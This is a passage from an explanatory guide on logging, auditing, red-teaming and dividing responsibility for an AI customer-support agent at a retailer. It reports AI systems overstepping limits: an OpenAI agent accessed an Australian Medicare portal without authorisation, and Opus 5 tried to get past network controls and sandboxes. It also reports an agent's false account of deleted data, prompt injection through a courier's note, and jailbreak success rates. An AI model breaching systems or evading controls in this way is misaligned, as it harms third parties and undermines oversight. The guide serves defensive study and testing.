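| Agent | Support assistant, release 12 | Whether the assistant or an employee issued the refund |
| Model | Name and exact version | Whether a problem began with a change of model |
| Instructions and policy | System prompt 31, refund policy 7 | Which rules applied that day |
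| Prompt | The customer's email | What she asked for |
| Retrieved text | Order 4417 (one kettle, $38, customer 530) and the courier's note | Whether outside text contained an injection |
| Tool call | Refund, order 4417, $38.00, "damaged" | What the model requested |
| Guardrail verdict | Allowed: under $100, right customer, no earlier refund | Whether the check ran, and on what facts |
| Human approval | None required | Who approved an exception, and when |
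| Result | Paid, with the payment company's reference number | Whether the money moved |

The version numbers matter because rules change. Staff might find an old $95 refund on a $38 kettle. It was issued under refund policy 7, which had no limit based on the price paid, so the guardrail applied the policy correctly and the mistake was in the policy. If policy 8, which adds that limit, had already been in force, the same refund would suggest a bug in the guardrail.

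The log should record each verdict with the facts behind it, because the source data may change later. Suppose the guardrail allowed a refund in March, when the order database listed the wrong buyer, and somebody corrected the database in April. Staff who check it in May can't tell why the guardrail allowed the refund. For a $140 refund that an employee approved, the approval field should also contain the details on the employee's screen, since "approved" alone wouldn't show whether the screen displayed the wrong order.

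### OpenTelemetry

The retailer's harness, its guardrail vendor and its cloud platform may each use a different name for the same field, which makes their records hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes common names for these fields, called semantic conventions. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times and a link to the operation that started it.

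The kettle run could have one span for the agent and five beneath it, three for calls to the model and two for the tools that look up the order and issue the refund. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model span's name combines the operation and the model, as in "chat gpt-4o-mini". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds span types for agents, which ordinary tracing lacks. In an example from the database company Greptime (2026), the span for creating an agent called "support-router" has one field for the operation and another for the agent's name.

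The conventions aren't finished. In April 2026, the documents for model spans and agent spans were both marked "Development". By August the conventions had moved to their own repository, and that month TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, described them as an emerging common vocabulary, not a finished schema. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, tools that already follow an older version should keep using it until the developer opts in to the new one. Two parts of the retailer's system could therefore follow different versions, so the retailer should store the version number with each trace.

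A deployer that accepts the default settings may also log less than it expects. Greptime notes that OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software library records prompts and answers only if the developer turns this on. With the setting off, the retailer's logs would include the fact that the model ran three times and how long each call took, but not the courier's note that redirected the assistant.

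### The agent's record and an outside one

Three records might describe the same refund. The model may write "I've refunded your $38", the harness may log that it ran the refund function, and the payment company may list a transfer of $38. The model's sentence is the weakest evidence because it is only generated text and can be wrong, as when Replit's agent reported that deleted data could not be restored. The harness's log is more reliable because ordinary code writes it. But it covers only what passes through the harness, and an agent that can run code on the same machine may be able to edit the log.

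The retailer can keep other records out of the agent's reach, at a gateway or in the operating system. Gateway records are more detailed, while operating system records cover more actions. Toyoda and colleagues describe the same trade-off for controls.

Sysdig, a security company that sells an operating system sensor, claims that about seven operating system processes run for every action an agent writes in its own log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* repeats this figure without saying how Sysdig measured it. A single command often starts several programs, so the figure doesn't mean that agents conceal six out of seven actions. Sysdig also says that a compromised agent can't tamper with the sensor's record. That is plausible as long as the agent has no administrator rights, which would let it switch the sensor off.

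The retailer already has a good outside record of refunds in the payment company's list, which it could compare with its own traces every night. If the traces contain 212 refunds and the payment company lists 214, either two refunds bypassed the harness or the logging failed. Staff can investigate both without having predicted how an agent might get around the harness.

### Making changes detectable

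Somebody with access to the log could still change it later. A hash function helps to detect this. It turns a text of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, each record's code also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the record at position *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code of the previous record and H is the hash function. Suppose the assistant refunded $380 instead of $38, and an employee later edits the log to hide the mistake. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

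| Record | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 4417 | a41f | a41f |
| 2. Refund $380, changed to $38 | 7c0e | 19d2 |
| 3. Send the reply | e583 | 5b6a |

The edit changes the code of record 2 and therefore the code of record 3. If the employee leaves the old codes in place, they no longer match the records. If the employee recalculates them all, the chain is consistent again but ends in 5b6a. The retailer can catch this if it regularly sends the latest code to a separate system that the employee can't change, because that system still has e583.

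The chain reveals that somebody changed a record but doesn't restore the original, so the retailer also needs a backup. The chain can't detect a record that was false from the start or an action that nobody logged. Someone could also change or remove the newest records before the retailer sends the next code, so it should send codes often.

Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends that customers who export records from the company's systems store a hash of each record, along with its source, the query and the time. Separate hashes can reveal a changed record but not a missing one. Anthropic's interface provides no total count or checksum, so the company also advises customers to log where each export began and ended and how many records it contained.

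### Who has which part of the story

Neither the provider nor the retailer can log everything about the kettle refund. The provider can log the email, the tool call and its own classifiers' scores, and the retailer can log the login, the payment and any later complaint.

The retailer can log its support assistant itself, but when employees use Claude in Anthropic's own apps, most of the trace is on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an interface that business customers can use to retrieve those records. A sample entry contains the time, the organisation, the type of event ("claude_chat_created") and the identifiers of the chat and project. It also lists the user's email address, account number, network address and browser. It doesn't include the conversation, but Claude Enterprise customers can request chats and files separately.

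These identifiers let the retailer connect Anthropic's records with its own. Suppose an employee uploads a spreadsheet of card numbers to Claude. The Compliance API can supply the event and the file, and the retailer's logs may show that the same person downloaded the spreadsheet from the payment system five minutes earlier. Security teams often make such connections in a SIEM, a system that collects security records from many sources. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a product that can combine OpenTelemetry data with data from the Compliance API.

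The events are available within a minute, but Anthropic starts recording most of them only when the customer first switches on the API. A retailer that switches it on after an incident will find few events from that incident.

The Compliance API also doesn't return prompts or answers from software that reaches Claude with an API key, such as the retailer's support assistant. It leaves out images in session transcripts, the model's hidden reasoning, and Claude Code when a company runs it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The customer has to fill these gaps with its own logs where it can.

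The retailer can also collect employees' transcripts through inference hooks, because its security server already receives them. Anthropic suggests that a customer can archive every transcript as it arrives and always return "allow". The hook system itself keeps only metadata, such as verdicts and times, and each denial also appears in the Compliance API's feed.

### Privacy and deletion

A complete trace also creates another copy of somebody's personal information. The kettle email contains a name and an address, and the next email may describe an injury. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. But investigators would prefer to keep everything, because they can't know beforehand which detail will matter.

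The retailer can set different retention and access rules for the text and the rest of the trace. It might mask card numbers before writing anything to the log, keep emails and replies for 90 days, and keep order numbers, tool calls, versions and verdicts for two years. A small group of staff could have access to the text, while the engineers who watch for faults work from the other fields. The retailer should also log who opens the traces. Anthropic does this for the Compliance API by logging every request for records, including which key was used.

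Deleting an email breaks a hash chain calculated from it. To avoid this, the retailer can combine each email with a random number, put only the hash of the two in the chain, and store the email and the number elsewhere. It can then delete both without breaking the chain. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a short text, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility until a hash matches.

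The provider's retention periods matter too. For the Compliance API, Anthropic sets out several:

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Activity records | Six years |
| Chats and files | As long as the customer's policy allows, unless the user deletes them sooner |
| Transcripts of sessions on employees' computers | Six years by default, or the customer's own limit |
| The same transcripts, for customers set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law | 30 days |

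When an employee deletes a chat, the API still lists it with the time of deletion but can't return the text. If the retailer shortens its retention period, older session transcripts become unavailable immediately, and lengthening the period doesn't restore them. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has to export the records it needs before they are deleted or expire.

Some customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them. This reduces what could leak from the provider, but if the provider later discovers a new kind of misuse, it can't search those customers' past conversations for it. When such a contract covers sessions on employees' computers, the Compliance API leaves out their transcripts, so the customer's own records may be the only ones.

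### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a legal minimum for logging in systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A shop's AI assistant that issues small refunds probably isn't one of them. The Act uses "provider" differently, to mean the company that develops a high-risk system, or has another company develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a hiring tool on a rented foundation model can therefore be the provider under the Act without having trained the model.

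Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The system's provider (under Article 19) and its deployer (under Article 26(6)) must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must do so for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

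The words "under its control" matter when a hiring tool runs on its developer's servers and the employer receives only a ranking, because the developer then has most of the logs. The employer should secure access to them in its contract in case it later wants to investigate a complaint.

The Act lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act states what the logs are for but doesn't specify the fields.

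Standards bodies are working on the details of logging for AI systems. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes requirements for logging events and a common structure for the records, called an information model. In June 2026, ISO listed it as under publication, and the German standards body DIN listed a final European draft based on it. An earlier entry on iTeh Standards' catalogue page *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

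VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, describes another draft standard, EN 18229-1, which refers to the ISO standard and also covers the events that deployers need to monitor. The drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

### The Medicare portal

A company that keeps all these records can still miss an incident if nobody examines them, and somebody also has to tell the people affected. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved non-public files as well as public data.

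Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
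| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it |

OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions, but its security team took up to 55 days to document the access. The company found it in a review of billions of test and training runs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the review followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the review would have come too late.

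OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day.

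The government hadn't detected the access on its own. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A website's logs can include an agent's requests, but not the task the agent was working on.

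Neither OpenAI's records nor Australia's were enough to settle what had happened. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information its agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia still began its own forensic investigation. This was reasonable, because OpenAI's statement depended on how complete its records were and how well it had searched them.

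By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its models and about 7,000 processors. By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting deadlines but don't yet create a duty to report.

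The retailer faces the same delays on a smaller scale. If its nightly comparison finds two unexplained refunds, a named employee should have to investigate them the next morning, and the retailer should have a written rule for when to tell the customers and the provider. It also needs an address for reporting security problems that outsiders can find and that somebody checks at weekends.

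## What does red-teaming find that the other layers miss?

Staff can learn from a trace only after something has happened, but red-teaming lets them look for a failure before a customer or an attacker finds it. Red-teaming also tests the whole assistant at once, including the gaps between its layers, while the other layers mostly check for problems that somebody foresaw. A tester who asked for $95 back on the $38 kettle would quickly have found the gap in refund policy 7.

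The term "red-teaming" covers a wide range of work. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found no settled meaning for it. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". For a deployer, the most important distinction is between attacks on a model and attacks on a finished application.

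### Testing the model and testing the shop's assistant

The provider attacks its model before release, mainly to find severe harms that could arise wherever people use it. To judge whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic uses automated tests, attacks by outside experts and trials that measure how much the model helps people. Anthropic may skip the most laborious of these if the model is no more capable than its predecessors.

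The retailer instead needs to know whether a customer can get a refund on somebody else's order, and whether a line in a courier's note can change where an email goes. The provider can't answer either question, because its tests don't include the retailer's order database, refund tool or system prompt.

The same model can do more damage in one job than in another. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), compares a model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patients' medical records. A made-up detail that is harmless in a story is dangerous in a medical record. The researchers also warn that an attack that succeeds against a bare model may fail against a product because other components block it. Testers who attack only the model will miss faults in the databases, filters and cloud services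 around it.

Red-teaming can find flaws that have little to do with AI. In one case, a video-processing application used an outdated software component with a well-known type of flaw that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product team updated the component and cut off its access to the network. Safety training couldn't have prevented this, and a content guardrail would have had no suspicious text to flag.

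*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice focuses too much on the model and starts too late. It proposes that testers question a project from its first planning meeting, including whether it needs AI at all. At the retailer, somebody could have asked whether the assistant should issue refunds itself or only prepare them for staff to approve. That decision is much easier to change before anyone has written the software.

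### A round of testing at the retailer

The retailer starts with a copy of the assistant that uses fictional customers, a test account at the payment company and a mail server that delivers nothing. Staff then list the outcomes they want to avoid. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible consequences and working backwards to how they could happen, because testers who start from a list of attacks are less likely to find problems that matter.

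Each harm needs a test and a definition of failure:

| Harm | Test | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The shop refunds too much | A customer asks for $95 back on a $38 kettle | The payment test account shows more than $38 |
| Private data leaves the shop | A delivery notice asks for a customer's order history | The test mail server receives the history |
| The assistant promises free goods | An angry customer keeps asking for compensation | The reply offers anything beyond the refund |
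| A customer in distress gets a poor answer | An email about a late parcel mentions self-harm | A trained reviewer judges the reply unsuitable |
| The shop turns away a harmless customer | "This kettle nearly killed me" | Any layer blocks the email |

Microsoft's red team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider an accidental failure probably worse than the same failure under attack.

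Software can vary the wording of each test and run it 20 times, since the model may respond differently each time. People then try things that the listed tests don't cover. Suppose the shop has recently given the assistant a tool for sending replacements. A tester from customer service, who knows what real customers ask for, gets a $38 refund and then a new kettle for the same complaint. The rule for each tool worked, but nobody had written a rule about using the two together.

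Staff score the results from records, such as the payment test account, where possible. Then they use the trace to decide which layer to fix. They could tell the model in the system prompt not to offer both a refund and a replacement, but a condition in both tools would prevent this every time. No such condition exists for the promise of free goods, so they might revise the policy that the guard model applies to replies. The blocked kettle complaint needs a different threshold.

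The retailer then adds the test to a permanent collection and reruns the collection after every change to the model, prompt, tools or guardrails. The collection has to include harmless requests, because a fix for one problem can create another. Majumdar and colleagues describe the same sequence of tracking a problem, ranking it, fixing it and checking the fix, and say that red-teaming without these steps is just a performance. Trying a few new versions of the failed test also helps, in case the fix works only for the original wording.

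### PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo

Several open-source tools can automate the repetitive part of this work. garak, a scanner supported by NVIDIA, sends a model large sets of prepared test prompts, scores the answers with detectors and reports which kinds of test the model failed. The retailer can use it to quickly check a model it is considering, but the prepared prompts don't cover refunds.

Microsoft's PyRIT is a set of parts for designing your own tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe its parts as collections of prompts, software that rewrites them in different forms, automated attackers that can hold a conversation, and scorers for text and other media. A tester sets a goal and combines the parts to pursue it. Microsoft also offers the AI Red Teaming Agent, a service based on PyRIT, and says the service covers agents as well as models.

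Promptfoo, which OpenAI has agreed to buy, works more like ordinary software testing. A developer writes inputs and expected results, and the tool runs them against one or more versions of a prompt, model or application. It can also generate attacks from a description of the application. The retailer could therefore use it to store and run its permanent collection of tests. According to VentureBeat, Promptfoo's own test of GPT-5.2 found that jailbreak success rates rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. A retailer that tests only single emails could therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable its assistant is.

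### What testers have learned in practice

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three-quarters were therefore more than a bare model.

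Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They recommend trying the simple ones first, since real attackers are more likely to use them. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which tests many models on the same questions and measures kinds of harm already defined. Red-teamers can discover new kinds, which later benchmarks may measure. Automation let the team test more widely, but people still had to choose which risks to test, judge specialised answers and recognise when a reply would upset somebody.

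These lessons come from one company's account of its own work, and the paper doesn't report how often each kind of attack succeeded. After another year of red-teaming agents, Microsoft (2026) added seven failure modes to its catalogue and reported that the work had proved some of its earlier predictions wrong. It also counted 99 security flaws published during 2025 in software related to MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The retailer will similarly need to revise its list of harms.

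*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most said red-teaming happened after the software was built, sometimes just before release, when fixing a serious problem would be expensive. One tester said his boss had hinted that they should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Of 15 red-teamers, 11 had hoped for help from automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

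The sample is small and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so the study can't establish how common these problems are. But a retailer can easily run into them if it asks the assistant's developer to test it the week before launch. Ren and colleagues also heard that testers who know how a system was built tend to follow the developers' thinking. Somebody from customer service or another company is less likely to do so.

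The test material can be narrow too. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. They conclude that the practitioners' idea of risk tends to leave out who will use a system, where and how. The retailer has to supply these details when it writes its own tests.

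### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

An attacker can write to the assistant more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Gray Swan collected attacks from a public competition, kept those that worked against several models, and measured how often they succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes the results from Anthropic's chart. The "if independent" columns show the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

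| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10, if independent | 100 attempts | 100, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |

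Every model did better over repeated attempts than the formula predicts, probably because some test cases are much harder for an attacker than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and succeed 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The attacker has succeeded in about 34% of cases after ten attempts and 63% after 100. These three figures almost exactly match the results for Opus 4.5. Other splits would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the cases are safe, but it does show how a low average can hide a large group of weak cases.

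If the retailer's assistant had the same pattern, a tester who ran each of 100 cases once would expect to find only about five of the 63 weak ones. Running each case ten times would reveal about 34. But once a case has survived 100 attempts, the retailer will probably learn less from another 100 than from a new case.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls these attacks "very strong", so the 4.7% rate doesn't apply to an ordinary hostile email. Even so, Willison concludes that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. The retailer can also make repeated attempts harder, for example by sending a customer's messages to staff after several flagged attempts.

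Newer models resist such attacks much better. Anthropic stopped using Gray Swan's benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum, and now reports results from one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the same attacks against Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 4.7% figure for Opus 4.5 came from the earlier benchmark, so the fall to 0.2% doesn't measure the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

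Attack success on Opus 5 still varied across the 14 computer-use scenarios. Without safeguards, about 7.5% of the 200 attempts succeeded in one scenario, and none succeeded in the other 13. The 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any scenario, so an engineer would learn more from the one where attacks worked.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer fixes the assistant, runs 100 attacks and none succeeds. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

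(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution, which is the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean attempts, the bound is about 3%, and at that rate 30 out of 1,000 attacks a year would still succeed. The retailer would need 3,000 clean attempts to lower the bound to 0.1%.

A failure found by red-teaming proves that the system can fail that way, which is more conclusive than a test that finds nothing. Red-teaming is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at certifying that none remain.

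The bound also depends on what counts as an independent attempt. Twenty runs of one email show how reliably the assistant handles that email, but they aren't 20 different attacks. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode, where no attack succeeded, attempts in the same scenario probably fail or succeed for similar reasons. The upper bound of 2.3% from counting the 129 scenarios is therefore safer than the 0.23% from treating all 1,290 attempts as independent.

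Even a large number of failed attacks is evidence only about attacks like those tried. If the retailer runs 3,000 attacks in English, it learns little about attacks in Hindi. The bound also does not apply after somebody changes the system prompt or an attacker invents a new kind of attack.

### Scoring errors and stale tests

A person or a model has to judge whether each attack succeeded. A language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they turned to specialists.

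Scoring errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the scorer catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would report about 15 successes, three times the true number. A scorer that misses failures is more dangerous, because it can make an unsafe system look safe. The retailer should have people read every flagged answer and a sample of the others.

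Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether attacks had worked in its browser test of Opus 4.5. The company said the judge caught nearly all successful attacks but could also count failed ones as successes, so the published success rates may be too high. In the later browser test of Opus 5, ordinary code in each environment checked whether the attack had achieved its aim. The retailer's payment test account provides the same check.

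Tests also become less useful over time, as developers fix the failures they know about, so Anthropic also uses attackers that adapt. These have limits too. In the coding test of Opus 5, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to the new one. But it had also practised on the exact test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, advantages that real attackers rarely have.

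The retailer should therefore keep its old tests to catch old failures that return, but judge its current protection by new tests. Customer complaints and traces are good sources of these. For example, the next round could include a group of accounts like the 60 that shared a delivery address.

### When a test causes harm

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during testing. Testers intend the models to attack practice targets in a closed environment. If they mistakenly leave that environment connected to the internet, an agent that follows its instructions can attack a company that never agreed to take part.

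Agents that try to get around restrictions make this harder to prevent. Anthropic reports that during evaluations, Opus 5 tried several times to get past a network control that blocked certain websites. It also reports that an earlier version of the model tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox, using an approach similar to one that had worked for another model in some training environments. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the same weakness.

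A shop's test is smaller but can still do damage. A successful attack pays out real money if the copy of the assistant has the live payment credential, and a test for data leaks can leak data if the copy is connected to the live mail server. The retailer should give the copy only test credentials, block all connections except those the test needs, and check these blocks before the first attack. A record outside the agent's reach and a person who can stop the run would limit the damage if something went wrong.

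Testing may also trigger the provider's misuse monitoring, which may not distinguish testers from attackers. The retailer should check the provider's rules before testing and ask whether it can use a separate account, so that a warning or suspension doesn't interrupt service to customers.

Testers may have to read disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers need to be able to stop when necessary and to get mental health support. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. A retailer's tests will probably involve much less of this material than a provider's, but whoever reviews the replies about self-harm should have agreed to do it and been trained.

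## Who is responsible for which layer?

When a test or a complaint reveals a failure in the retailer's assistant, the company that has to fix it may not be the one that has to compensate any affected customer. Suppose the model follows an instruction hidden in a delivery notice and emails a customer's order history to a stranger. The provider could train the model to resist such instructions better, and the retailer could restrict where the assistant sends email. The customer has no contract with the provider and will probably complain to the retailer.

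Voluntary frameworks help companies divide the work of preventing and fixing failures. Contracts and laws also determine who has to pay.

### From cloud computing to AI

Cloud companies have long divided security work with their customers under the name "shared responsibility". If a shop rents a bare server, the cloud company secures the building, machine and network, and the shop secures its own software and data. If the shop rents a finished email service, the cloud company runs nearly everything, but the shop still decides who gets an account.

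Microsoft applies this idea to AI with three layers. The platform layer runs the model and needs a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer connects the model to users, company data and other software, and needs its own safety system to inspect what passes between them. The usage layer covers which people have access, what they may do, and whether they know how attackers use AI to trick them.

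Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, so a company's share of the security work depends on what it buys. Microsoft recommends that companies start with a finished product, such as its own Copilot, because this leaves them with the least to design and secure. The reasoning is sound, though Microsoft also profits when customers follow the advice.

Three layers are too few when different companies train the model, host it and build the application. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved in May 2026 by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has five. It adds a layer for the model provider and another for the organisation's own rules and legal obligations. In an article introducing the framework, CoSAI (2026) lists Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors, so companies that sell models helped decide what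 model providers should be responsible for.

The framework's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The table applies the five layers to the retailer's assistant, assuming the retailer built it on a model it rents through a cloud platform.

| Layer | Accountable party | Duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Retailer | Decide which refunds the assistant may issue, train the staff who approve exceptions, plan for incidents | Written policy, list of risks, training records |
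| Information | Retailer | Decide which customer records the assistant may read and how long to keep them | Privacy assessment, data classification |
| Application | Retailer, as developer | Build the refund check, text guardrails, tool permissions and a way to stop the assistant | Test results, traces, records of stop tests |
| Platform | Cloud platform | Secure the servers, keep customers' data apart, report incidents | Independent security audit, summary of attack tests |
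| Model | Model provider | Train and test the model, document its known weaknesses, announce new versions | Model or system card, red-team results |

If the retailer had hired a software company to build the assistant, that company would be accountable for the application layer.

After the leak of the order history, the provider would be accountable for how easily the model follows injected instructions, and for having documented that weakness. The platform would have to show that the leak didn't spread to other customers' data. The retailer would have to explain, as developer, why the assistant could send an order history to an unknown address and, as the deploying organisation, why the assistant had access to the full history. CoSAI uses a similar leak as an example and argues that dividing responsibility this way replaces the search for one culprit with a list of controls to repair.

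The rule of one accountable party per component leaves some boundaries unclear. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for "content filtering and moderation" and the application developer accountable for "application safety systems". A guardrail that the retailer buys to screen replies could fall into either category. For agents that need a person only for exceptions, CoSAI departs from the rule and has the application developer share accountability with the supplier of the agent software.

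The retailer's assistant comes close to this level of autonomy. CoSAI expects organisations with such agents to test the off switch every month or after each deployment, review permissions regularly and keep comprehensive logs of the agents' actions. The framework is voluntary and leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law.

### What providers' contracts require and promise

A provider's usage policy restricts what deployers may do with its model. Anthropic's 2025 policy required customer-facing chatbots to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they were dealing with AI. It also required a qualified professional to review advice in areas such as law, health or finance before a product gave it to consumers. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The retailer's assistant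 would need the disclosure, but refunding a kettle is unlikely to count as a high-stakes decision.

Under their commercial terms in 2025, both companies supplied their services "as is", without promising that the model's answers would be correct. They generally capped their liability at about what the customer had paid them over the previous 12 months. Both agreed to defend business customers against certain claims that the service infringed intellectual property.

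Suppose the retailer pays a provider $6,000 a year, and a fault in the model leads to $50,000 in claims from customers. Even if the retailer could show that the provider broke the contract, it would probably recover no more than about $6,000 under such a cap. The provider's promise to defend the retailer against intellectual property claims wouldn't cover a false statement about refunds.

In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim reports on a discussion of these contracts that AI Singapore held with people from industry, government and universities. Large deployers can sometimes negotiate, and banks do so because regulators hold them directly liable for failures and biases in the AI systems they use. Smaller deployers may have to accept the standard terms or go without the product, particularly if the few available providers all offer similar terms. Laws on unfair contract terms limit how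 far a company can pass its risks to others, but how much they protect business customers varies between countries.

A small retailer probably can't change the liability cap, but it can choose between suppliers on other terms. Useful ones include notice before the provider withdraws a model version, a deadline for reporting incidents, and access to test results. The same applies to its guardrail vendor. None of these contracts binds the shop's customers, who can still make claims against the shop.

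### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties by role, and one company can have several roles. The table leaves out most exceptions.

| Role | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also test the model by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025 |
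| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Manage risks, test and document the system, make logging and human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Provider of a chatbot or content generator (Article 50) | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, mark generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 |
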